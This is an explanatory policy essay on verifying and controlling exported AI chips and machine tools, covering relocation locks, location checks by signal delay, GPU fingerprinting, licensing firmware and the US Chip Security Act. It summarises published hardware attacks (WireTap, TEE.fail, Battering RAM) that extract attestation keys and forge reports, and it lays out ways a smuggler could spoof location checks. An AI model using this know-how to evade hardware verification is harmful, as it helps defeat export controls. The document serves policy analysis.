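Computer-controlled machine tools cut metal precisely enough to make parts for aircraft and nuclear equipment, so governments restrict their export. A builder can check the first buyer but has little control over resale. In December 2007 the Japanese builder Yamazaki Mazak announced that it was fitting relocation detectors to every new machine, according to the trade magazine American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007). The magazine's commentary *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* cited an earlier case in which four former executives of another company received prison sentences.

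When a Mazak machine detects that it has been moved, it stops itself, and Mazak decides whether to supply the unique code needed to restart it. The lock works without a network connection, so an owner can't avoid it by staying offline, and a factory that loses its internet connection isn't interrupted. But the owner has the whole machine, so someone able to disable the detector or replace the control electronics would recover everything the machine can do. In this respect it is much closer to a local lock than to a Starlink terminal.

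The lock can also stop machines whose owners have done nothing wrong. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns that strong vibration can stop a machine too, and even a factory rearranging its floor may need the builder's help. Mazak's American president acknowledged that some customers might be reluctant to buy machines with detectors.

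Other builders adopted similar systems. DMG MORI, a large Japanese-German company, says it puts GPS-based detectors on all its machines to prevent military use after an unauthorised sale or a bankruptcy. There is no well-documented public case of a relocation lock stopping a diversion. Successes would be hard to detect, because a smuggler who gives up leaves no record and a builder that refuses to issue an unlock code has little reason to announce it.

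DMG MORI machines have reached Russian military suppliers. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, NACP, reported that two arrived in July 2022 at Promtech-Dubna, a company under American and European sanctions, and traced them to DMG MORI's plant in the Russian city of Ulyanovsk. NACP also identified two local service firms with military customers, one of them linked to the wife of the head of DMG MORI's Russian subsidiary. Staff who install and repair machines might know how to get a relocated one running, but it is unclear whether these two machines had working relocation detectors. The case shows that DMG MORI's controls as a whole failed, but not that anyone defeated the lock.

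DMG MORI disputes any suggestion that it allowed the trade. It replied to the allegations that it had stopped all production at Ulyanovsk and kept only three employees there. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company condemned "internal Russian sales" made without its management's knowledge. Customs data cited elsewhere by the Centre put Russian imports of machines and components from the German builder Spinner at almost $15 million between February 2022 and June 2023. These imports show continuing demand for Western tools, but they are evidence about relocation locks only if the machines had them.

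Russia later placed the Ulyanovsk plant under state control, and DMG MORI said it had lost control of its subsidiary. A takeover like this doesn't trigger a relocation lock, because the new owner can keep using the machines in the factory without moving them.

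## Laboratory tests: forged attestations and measured distance

An AI chip that reports to a verifier has to prove its identity and location. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested both kinds of proof on real server processors and GPUs. Theft figures don't measure how well such proofs would resist a skilled owner with physical access to the server, because most thieves never try to forge anything.

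### Keys read from memory traffic

Server processors from Intel and AMD have a protected mode, called a trusted execution environment, for programs that the server's operator should not be able to read or alter. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, and its TDX protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. AMD's version is SEV-SNP. In all three, the processor encrypts the protected memory and signs attestation reports with a key that the operator is not supposed to learn.

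The memory itself sits on separate modules, so the encrypted data has to cross the circuit board. An owner can watch it there with an *interposer*, a small board that fits between the processor and a memory module. In simplified form, the processor stores

*e* = Enc(*K*, *a*, *m*),

where *m* is the data, *a* is its address in memory and *K* is a secret encryption key. The same data at the same address always gives the same *e*. Intel's earlier PC processors avoided this weakness but could encrypt only 512 megabytes. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, explain that Intel gave up the stronger method to raise the limit to a terabyte. An observer can't decrypt *e*, but can learn to recognise it when it appears again.

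That is enough to extract a signing key. Intel's attestation uses ECDSA, the signature method that Sony misused on the PlayStation 3. While computing a signature, the processor looks up entries in a table according to the digits of the secret number *k*. An observer who recognises the encrypted entries can work out *k*. The other numbers are known, so rearranging the signature formula gives the private key:

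*sk* = (*s* · *k* − *z*) / *r*.

One signature is enough, even though Intel's software, unlike Sony's, chose a new *k* each time.

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University first demonstrated this kind of attack, called WireTap, on SGX servers with DDR4 memory, an older generation. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes, using physical access and less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment. They then used forged reports to obtain keys that decrypted data across each of two blockchain networks, Phala and Secret, which rely on SGX to keep customers' data private. They also showed that an attacker could fake proof of storing files on Crust, a storage network.

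The same group then extended the attack to DDR5, the newer generation of memory, and named it TEE.fail. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues again spent less than $1,000, and used tweezers and simple soldering irons. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. The key let them sign any SGX or TDX report, even with no protection running. They showed how a dishonest operator could use this against BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system, to steal secrets and profit by trading ahead of other users.

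The group obtained less from AMD's newest processors. They extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key. But Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret of an older AMD server processor, and could then forge attestation reports for any firmware version.

### Battering RAM

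Battering RAM, an attack by researchers in Belgium and Britain, redirects memory traffic, whereas WireTap and TEE.fail only observe it. The attack's interposer behaves normally while the server starts up, so it passes the startup checks. When the attacker flips a switch, the interposer redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that the attack exposed SGX-protected memory in readable form and broke AMD's attestation on fully patched systems.

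The attacker needs only brief access to the server, so a data-centre technician could install the interposer, or someone could tamper with a memory module during shipping. The researchers' device works only with DDR4, but they expect a more advanced one could attack DDR5. Their earlier attack, BadRAM, needed $10 of equipment, and Intel and AMD fixed it with software. KU Leuven, the Belgian university involved, says Battering RAM is much harder to fix because the weakness is in the hardware.

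| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |
| Physical access | Interposer at a memory module | Interposer at a memory module, fitted in a brief visit | Interposer at a memory module |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the attackers obtained | Attestation key | Readable SGX memory; broken AMD attestation | Intel attestation key; a program's keys on AMD |
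| Did a false attestation pass? | Yes, in attacks on Phala and Secret | Yes on AMD systems in the laboratory, with no reported test on an outside service | Yes, in applications that also check Nvidia GPUs |
| Makers' response | Intel: out of scope | Intel and AMD: out of scope | Intel: out of scope; AMD: no fix planned |

### Attacks the makers had excluded

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that its protection was never meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no fix. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the memory encryption on existing processors, so the attack should work for as long as people use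 them.

A threat model that excludes physical attacks does not help a regulator, because the owner of a restricted AI chip has unlimited physical access to it. Microsoft had assumed the same of owners when it designed the Xbox One.

Chuang and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is memory encryption that gives a different result each time it encrypts the same data, which needs new processors and more research to make it work with large memories. The other is to accept reports only from processors known to be in a secure building. Several blockchain services began doing this after the attack, some through the Proof of Cloud approach described earlier. But this again requires trusting whoever runs the building, who might be the smuggler.

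### What TEE.fail meant for Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have a device key and can sign their own attestation reports. However, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the security of their protected mode, called confidential computing, notes that this mode can't operate independently of the server's main processor. The design described in *C8s* (2026) combines the GPU's report with one from the main processor, and uses the processor as the basis for trusting the rest of the system. The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in protected mode, and the processor's report is supposed to show that the program using that GPU is also genuine and protected.

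Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and combined it with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. They tested this on two applications built with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software in protected virtual machines. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was an interface to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection. This relay worked because the researchers had forged the only evidence of which computer the GPU was in.

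The researchers did not extract the GPU's own key, which matters for export controls. An owner could immediately use the forged processor report to hide what a server is running. But to hide the location of a particular GPU, the owner would still need that GPU, or a copy of its key, to answer each challenge that names it.

Nobody outside Nvidia has shown publicly how hard it would be to extract the GPU's key. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, quotes James Petrie, a computer-security specialist, who says that the key is on the chip, not on a separate part, and that removing it would take highly specialised tools. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, reply that such tools exist. Laboratories already use focused ion beams and laser microscopes to extract secrets from other chips, and Nvidia's protected mode is not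 designed to resist advanced physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart also found it unclear how well Nvidia had secured the H100's key. They estimated that if that security proved too weak, developing better chips would take at least two years.

### Turning a delay into a distance

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip, because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and an owner can fake them. The main alternative uses the speed of light.

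Suppose a verifier controls a server at a known place, called a *landmark*. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random challenge and starts a timer. The chip signs the challenge and returns it after a total time *T*, of which it spent *p* on processing. The signal travelled the distance *d* twice in the remaining time, at a speed of at most *v*. So

2*d* ≤ *v*(*T* − *p*), and therefore *d* ≤ *v*(*T* − *p*) / 2.

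If the answer takes 10 milliseconds and processing takes no time, a signal at the speed of light in a vacuum gives

*d* ≤ 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,500 km.

Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which gives a limit of about 1,000 km.

An owner can delay the answer but can't send it early, because the chip can't sign the number before receiving it. Adding 10 milliseconds to the example doubles the limit in fibre to 2,000 km. The larger circle still contains the chip's true location, but also many other places. A fast answer to a landmark in Singapore shows that the chip's key is near Singapore, while a slow answer could come from almost anywhere. Mulligan notes that an owner who slowed every answer would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, which could prompt an investigation. But congested networks also slow answers, and O'Gara and colleagues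 list avoiding false alarms among the unsolved problems.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that an owner might also shorten the delay by using private fibre or other fast connections. This can't beat the limit above, but it can mislead a verifier that uses typical internet delays to estimate distance more precisely. Suppose ordinary traffic takes such indirect routes that it covers only 100,000 km of straight-line distance per second. The verifier would then take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean 500 km, although a chip with a direct fibre could be 1,000 km away. A verifier that assumes fibre speed could also be misled, because radio signals travel faster through air, at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum.

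Processing time causes a similar problem. If the verifier subtracts 5 milliseconds for signing but the owner's chip signs in 1, the chip will appear 400 km nearer, measured along the fibre, than it is. A cautious verifier subtracts only the time that no owner could avoid, and accepts a wider circle of possible locations.

A stolen key defeats the test. Singapore is about 2,600 km from Shenzhen, so a challenge sent between them by fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds to come back. A verifier in Singapore that required an answer within 5 milliseconds would therefore catch a chip moved to Shenzhen. But if the smuggler has extracted the chip's key, an ordinary computer left in Singapore can sign each challenge at once, and the verifier correctly measures the distance to that computer instead of the chip.

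### The H100 trial and later location tests

The basic method has worked on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration that used Google Cloud Run servers as landmarks. Cloud Run runs customers' programs on Google's computers, so the testers didn't have to build their own landmarks. Transformer gives no accuracy figure, and Avellar and Grunewald call the version "rudimentary". The trial shows that an H100 can take part in a timed challenge, but we can't estimate from it how closely a verifier could locate the chip or how often it would catch a smuggler.

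Nvidia has since built its own software, which estimates which country a chip is in from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the company had demonstrated it privately to customers.

The most detailed figures come from Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented GPUs as ordinary cloud customers, without access to any built-in key, and tested whether the machines were where the providers claimed. In the first test, a machine in Sofia sent signals to landmarks around the world. The delays ruled out nine of the ten other cities on the researchers' list, but not Reykjavik, roughly 3,700 km away. They needed information about the network's owner to settle on Sofia.

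They got much better results by reversing the direction and timing signals to the machine from many landmarks, using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. Of the 169 devices that reached a B200, a recent Nvidia AI chip, they discarded one because its delay was impossibly short for its registered position. The shortest remaining delay was 0.79 milliseconds, which at fibre speed puts the chip at most 79 km from that device.

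| Machine | Landmarks used | Tightest distance limit | Estimated location | False locations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in Sofia, signals sent outward | 30 | 3,168 km | Not precise enough | 9 of 10 |
| V100, signals sent inward | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| B200, signals sent inward | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |

The V100 result was less precise because its nearest landmark was farther away. A limit of 298 km may be enough to show which country a chip is in if the data centre is in the middle of a large country, but not if it is near a border. Most of the false locations were also easy to reject. Those in the Sofia test included Sydney, Tokyo and San Francisco, but a regulator would need to tell neighbouring countries apart.

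No host in these tests was trying to cheat. Alpay and Alpay checked false claims against the measurements, but no one moved a GPU and tried to disguise its new location. They acknowledge that a host with physical control can cut the power, refuse the test or add delay.

### Identifying a chip without a key

Two chips of the same model differ slightly, because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform. Software can measure those differences through small variations in timing. A verifier could use these variations as a *fingerprint* to identify a chip, instead of relying on a key, so extracting the key would not help a smuggler.

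Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200 GPUs, a more recent model than the H100. Their program makes different parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and records the order in which they succeed. The verifier sends a number that changes the details of the race, so the owner can't replay an old answer. They ran the program 480 times, used most of the runs as a reference, and matched the rest to the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they measured each chip twice and kept the better match, this rose to 100%.

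These are good results for a first attempt, but not good enough for a large fleet. At 98.8% accuracy, checking a million chips once would produce about 12,000 mistakes. Even the 100% result has a 95% confidence interval that goes down to 98.5%, at which there would be 15,000 mistakes. Tee and Happel also haven't established whether a fingerprint survives transport, a restart or a change in temperature.

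Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who could make the program just 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a round trip by fibre to a chip 2,900 km away. Tee and Happel recognise that the method is secure only if nobody can speed up the program or simulate the chip quickly enough.

The verifier also has to record each chip's answers before the sale. Daily checks over five years would need 1,825 different challenges. With eight reference runs per challenge, as in the experiment, the factory would spend nearly 12 hours measuring each chip. Monthly checks would reduce that to 23 minutes.

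Alpay and Alpay avoid the timing problem by measuring the fingerprint and the distance separately. They argue that a relay then fails because a second GPU elsewhere can't reproduce the first one's fingerprint. This is true of a relay to another GPU, but their distance test timed the reply from the host's network port, which can answer without a GPU. A dishonest host could make both measurements look right by putting a cheap computer near the landmark to answer the timed signals and passing the fingerprint program on to the real GPU in another country.

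### From one machine to thousands

A single working attack proves that a processor's attestation can fail, but a location test that works on a few cooperative machines doesn't prove that it would work against a dishonest owner. Neither result shows what it would cost to repeat the attack or the test thousands of times.

For a forger, that cost depends largely on how the verifier uses the keys. If it accepts any valid key, an owner can extract one and sign false reports for every server they have. If it records which key belongs to which server and rejects duplicates, the owner has to repeat the attack on each server. At WireTap's 45 minutes per key, one set of equipment would need 750 hours to attack 1,000 servers, or about a month of continuous work. Ten sets, for less than $10,000 in all, would finish in just over three days. These estimates leave out the time to fit the interposers, failed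 attempts and damaged servers, but those would have to be very expensive to deter someone who owns 1,000 AI servers.

This estimate is for server processor keys. Extracting a key from inside a GPU would probably cost far more, but such forecasts have a poor record. Memory interposers were estimated to cost $170,000, and Chuang and colleagues spent about $1,000.

The verifier's basic costs look low. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the new firmware would cost under $1 million, and that a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers, at about $25,000 each per year, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a million chips, the landmarks would cost at most $12.50 per chip per year. Investigating suspicious results could cost more. If congestion made one in a thousand honest chips look too distant each day, the verifier would have 1,000 false alarms a day. O'Gara and colleagues still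 consider it an open question whether these methods can work for millions of chips.

Landmarks can also fail or come under attack. Avellar and Grunewald point out that someone who took control of one could report false times. A chip also can't answer a challenge until someone installs it and connects it to a network. A smuggler who diverts a shipment on the way to its first data centre doesn't have to fake a location, because the verifier has never received reports from those chips and so can't notice that they have stopped.

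## AI chips that report to a verifier: designs, laws and objections

Designs differ in what happens to a chip that fails a location test or doesn't answer one. Some chips would only report, leaving people to act on the results. Others would stop working when a permit ran out. In the most elaborate proposal, thousands of small circuits inside a single chip would each need a permit.

### Chips that only report

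The strictest option now before Congress would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A landmark server could then check that location by timing the chip's replies, as in the H100 trial. The chip itself does not act on the result. A chip that stops responding keeps working, and the verifier records a missed check-in for somebody to investigate. The investigator can usually find the company that bought the chip but may never find the chip.

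Nvidia already offers customers a related tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says customers can use it to monitor their chips' performance across several data centres, and that the data could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. An honest company could use such a tool to notice that some of its chips had gone missing, but a company diverting chips would have little reason to run it.

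Mistakes harm honest owners less under this design than under the others. If a network fault stops 1,000 chips from reporting, their owner has to answer questions, but the chips keep running.

### Chips that need a licence to run

A designer can make silence costly by having the chip stop without a permit. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, works out a firmware version of *offline licensing*, an idea that the CNAS paper had described in outline. A regulator signs a small file for one chip. In simplified form, it is

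*L* = Sign(*rk*, (*d*, *n*, *y*)),

where *rk* is the regulator's private key, *d* is the chip's identity number, *n* is the licence's serial number and *y* is the number of clock cycles it allows. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence with a valid signature, the right *d*, and an *n* higher than any it has used before. The firmware records *n*, adds *y* to the chip's allowance and starts counting down. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

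Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, it would last

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds,

or just under seven days.

The clock ticks whether or not the chip is doing useful work, so an owner can't make the allowance last longer by giving the chip less to do. Switching the chip off doesn't help either, because it discards the unused part of a licence. Licences that count computations lack this protection. But even an honest owner needs a new licence if the chip restarts halfway through the week.

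The chip never needs a live connection. An owner can collect the chips' identity numbers, email them to the regulator and carry the licences back into the building. A data centre that stays off the internet for security could therefore comply, which it couldn't do with location pings. If the owner stops applying or the regulator refuses, the firmware halts the chip when the allowance runs out, so the regulator doesn't have to notice a missed check-in.

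The scheme then depends on the firmware, which secure boot has to protect. Petrie concluded from Nvidia's published description of the H100 that the chip already had the essential features, including ones that check the firmware's signature and prevent a return to older versions. Petrie roughly estimated that a first working version would take three months and a sturdier one six.

Petrie also thought the job was probably simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter, since the chip wouldn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. But a mistaken release signed by Nvidia could defeat offline licensing, as one defeated the limiter. Smugglers would have good reason not to install a firmware fix, and Petrie warned that chips could keep using a flawed release indefinitely if their owners never replaced it.

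The chip also needs somewhere to record used licences where the owner can't erase them. Petrie suggests fuses inside the chip, but guesses that only tens or hundreds may be free. With 100 fuses, one per licence, and a five-year working life, each licence would have to last at least

1,825 / 100 ≈ 18 days.

A smuggler who disconnected just after a renewal would get 18 days of use instead of seven. In Petrie's alternative, the chip generates a random number each time it starts and waits for a licence that includes that number. This needs no fuses, but the owner has to contact the regulator at every restart.

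Owners could also stockpile licences before diverting a chip. To prevent this, the regulator could withhold each new licence until the chip signs a report showing that it has used the last one. Like the location tests, this defence relies on the device key.

Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version but hopes they would be too expensive or unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips.

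### Thousands of permit checks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading enforcement across the chip in thousands of independent "security blocks". Each block would control a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as a circuit that adds numbers or a switch that routes data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

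Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a 128-bit random number, which the owner passes to the authoriser, the body that decides whether the chip may run. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block verifies the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuitry, adds to its allowance, and subtracts one for every operation it permits. If no new licence arrives, the allowance falls to zero and the block stops doing its part of the work. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is disconnected, shielded and in an unknown place.

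The blocks would take up little room. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use

10,000 × 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.5%

of the transistors in an H100. The authoriser would have more to do. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks and every block renewed twice a day, it would have to sign about 230,000 licences a second.

Researchers have copied keys out of Intel's server processors, but an owner can't do this with the blocks because they hold no secret. The authoriser holds the private key instead, and losing it would do much more damage. A thief who had it could license any chip, and anyone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable all the chips. Petrie proposes secure backups, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must cooperate to sign.

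Voltage faults like those used on the Xbox One would be much harder to use here. Suppose a fault works 1% of the time, as on the Xbox One, and the attacker has to defeat 5,000 blocks. Defeating them all at once would be hopeless, and defeating them one at a time would take 500,000 attempts on average, or about six days per chip at one attempt a second. The attacker would also have to start again whenever the chip lost power. Petrie would add circuits that detect such faults and wipe the block's allowance. A fault or design flaw that affected every block at once would be more dangerous, so Petrie recommends building several different kinds of block into each chip.

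Petrie mainly considers, as the attacker, a secret project that has $1 billion and wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. For 10,000 chips, it could spend $100,000 on each, which is more than the $38,000 per chip at which escaping an expiring permit stopped being worthwhile in the owner's-choice example.

No chip on sale has these blocks. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates on-chip metering, including this design, as still needing research and development because nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips in use would have it. Ansari sees the blocks' physical exposure across the chip as their weakness. A rival design puts one supervising processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, which is easier to protect but gives attackers a single target.

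| Design | When the chip goes silent | What enforces the result | What the holder of a diverted chip must defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location pings | It keeps working | Officials and inspectors | Nothing, if the holder doesn't mind the silence |
| Offline licensing in firmware | It halts when its allowance runs out | The chip's firmware | Secure boot, the meter or the halting mechanism |
| Embedded off-switches | Its blocks stop doing essential work when their allowances run out | Thousands of separate circuits | Most of the blocks |

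### What a vendor can still withhold

A console owner loses online play and downloads after a ban. Training or running an AI model needs electricity, data and usually other chips, all of which an owner can keep in one building without an internet connection. A vendor therefore can't block an AI chip's most valuable use by denying it online services.

The vendor can refuse software updates, but the owner may be able to download them on another machine and copy them over. To prevent that, the vendor would have to encrypt each update for a particular chip. An owner could also keep using the old software, giving up some speed and security as new models came out. Withholding support and repairs would hurt the owner more as chips began to fail, though an owner with hundreds of chips could take spare parts from some of them.

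Petrie (2024) suggests two further penalties for owners who refuse a firmware update. They could lose their warranty, or the favourable treatment they get when they apply to buy more chips abroad. Losing that treatment should worry a large cloud company that buys new chips every year, but it would hardly matter to a front company set up for one purchase.

Cloud access gives a vendor much more control, because the customer rents computing power from a data centre and never gets the chip. The operator can end the service at any time. But the operator has to know who its customers are, and the regulator has to trust the operator.

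A vendor that sells the chip outright has comparable control only through an expiring permit that the owner can't bypass.

### When a chip stops answering

Suppose a verifier monitors 100,000 exported chips. Smugglers have diverted 500 of them, and all 500 are silent. Of the other 99,500, 1% are silent for innocent reasons, such as repairs or network faults, which makes 995. The chance that a given silent chip is a diverted one is

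500 / (500 + 995) ≈ 33%.

So about one silent chip in three has been diverted. This would justify an investigation, but a regulator that punished every owner of a silent chip would be wrong about two times out of three. This share depends heavily on how reliably chips that have not been diverted report.

| Share of honest chips that are silent | Honest chips silent | Chance that a silent chip is diverted |
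|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 100 | 83% |
| 1% | 995 | 33% |
| 5% | 4,975 | 9% |

Inspectors then have to visit the sites. If the 1,495 chips that did not report were supposed to be at 40 sites, and each visit cost $10,000 (both invented figures), checking them all would cost $400,000, or $4 for each chip in the fleet. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Inspectors need a legal right to enter and a way to check each chip's identity instead of just counting them. They also need enough time to travel, but not so much that the owner could borrow replacement chips.

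Even a perfect inspection would establish only that 500 chips were missing. If those chips could only report, they would keep working wherever they were, and over five years they could provide 500 × 1,825, or about 910,000, chip-days of computing. If they needed 18-day licences to run, they could provide at most 9,000 chip-days, about 1% as much, as long as their holders had no stockpiled licences and couldn't defeat the firmware. The 995 chips with honest owners would be unaffected if those owners could still apply for licences by email.

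The example also assumes that smugglers let their chips go silent instead of leaving copied device keys to answer for them.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a law on such chips, the Chip Security Act. As introduced in May 2025, the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The text in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), from a database of AI laws and proposals, would also have required Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could have led to something like an off-switch.

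The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the chip security bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, an announcement by the bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The case gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

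The committee's text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives Commerce a year instead of 180 days. After that, every covered chip that a company exports, or transfers abroad, would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it. Location verification is now only one way to comply. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a later version offered for the House defence bill in June, lists these mechanisms:

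- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- regular statements from an American company, its subsidiary or another trusted organisation that all the chips are accounted for, if an American company keeps continuous control of them;
- location pings through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- anything else that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a prohibited country.

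The "attestations" in the text are company statements made by people, not chips. Of the three named mechanisms, only the location ping is a server check. Requirements can vary by region and by company under the text, so Commerce could choose audits for one country and pings for another.

The Act would not lead to offline licensing or embedded off-switches. It provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. A chip that halts without a licence plainly falls under the first exclusion. The Act would therefore mainly produce chips that report, or people who report on them, though it doesn't explicitly forbid Commerce to require the excluded mechanisms under other powers.

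The two 2026 versions also differ on the duty to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be. Commerce's final rule "includes" this duty in the committee's text but "may include" it in the June version. Both versions allow reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first, which would let many of the 995 honest owners in the example avoid a report. Without the duty, a company could see that its customers' chips had stopped responding and not be required by this rule to tell anyone.

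The June version doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so chips bought there and smuggled abroad might never have had a mechanism. Chips already abroad when the rule took effect would need one only if their owner transferred them again.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In July, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the measures, reported that Senate leaders would add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the Senate version (*Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026). One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, concerns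 chipmaking equipment.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that leaders might release the combined bill within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. On 5 December the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law, and its final wording could still differ from the June version.

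If the June wording became law in December 2026, Commerce would have to require the mechanisms by December 2027. It would have until December 2028 to assess improvements and could take another two years to require them.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who supports the Act, plans a bill that would go further and require chips to have an operating licence. He told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted rules to stop a chip from starting up unless it was properly licensed under export controls. A check only at start-up would be weaker than Petrie's design, because a diverted chip that was already running could continue until somebody restarted it. To prevent this, the licence would also need to expire during use.

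### The dispute over tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America, he described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia never put this in writing, and it didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation.

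The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Nvidia can probably make a chip answer a timed challenge, since the H100 trial and its own software already do much of this. But nobody has shown that the answers would stay reliable across a million chips, some of them owned by determined smugglers. The system as a whole can therefore fairly be called "untested", but "infeasible" is much harder to defend, especially as an objection to a law that accepts audits instead.

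Supporters of pings have the better argument on cost. Even at $12.50 per chip per year, landmark servers would cost little compared with the price of an AI chip. That figure excludes inspections, delays to honest customers and any sales lost to foreign competitors. Petrie's estimates for offline licensing cover development time but not the cost of a regulator that could process licences for every chip without interruption.

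Supporters also offer the industry something in return. Under the June version, Commerce would recommend ways to relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms, and Petrie (2024) argues that licensing might let makers sell to customers they would otherwise have to refuse. A regulator might accept more risk when approving exports if it could later detect that chips had been diverted. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast made the case mainly on security grounds, saying that exporters need confidence that chips won't reach the Chinese military.

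Security specialists worry that the mechanism itself could make chips less secure. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against putting kill switches or backdoors in chips because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. This objection is strong against embedded off-switches, because the authoriser's key would be an obvious target. Petrie (2025) accepts that the blocks must not let anyone stop legitimate work or secretly extract data. The objection is weaker against location pings, since someone who took over the landmarks could collect or falsify location data but not switch off the chips. But the firmware that answers the pings is extra code with access to the chip, and it could contain bugs.

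Other critics think the Act is too weak. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that it calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, so an owner could prepare for the inspectors. The wording would let Commerce require surprise visits but wouldn't oblige it to. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long and wants the government's record of each exported chip's location and user to be compulsory instead of optional.

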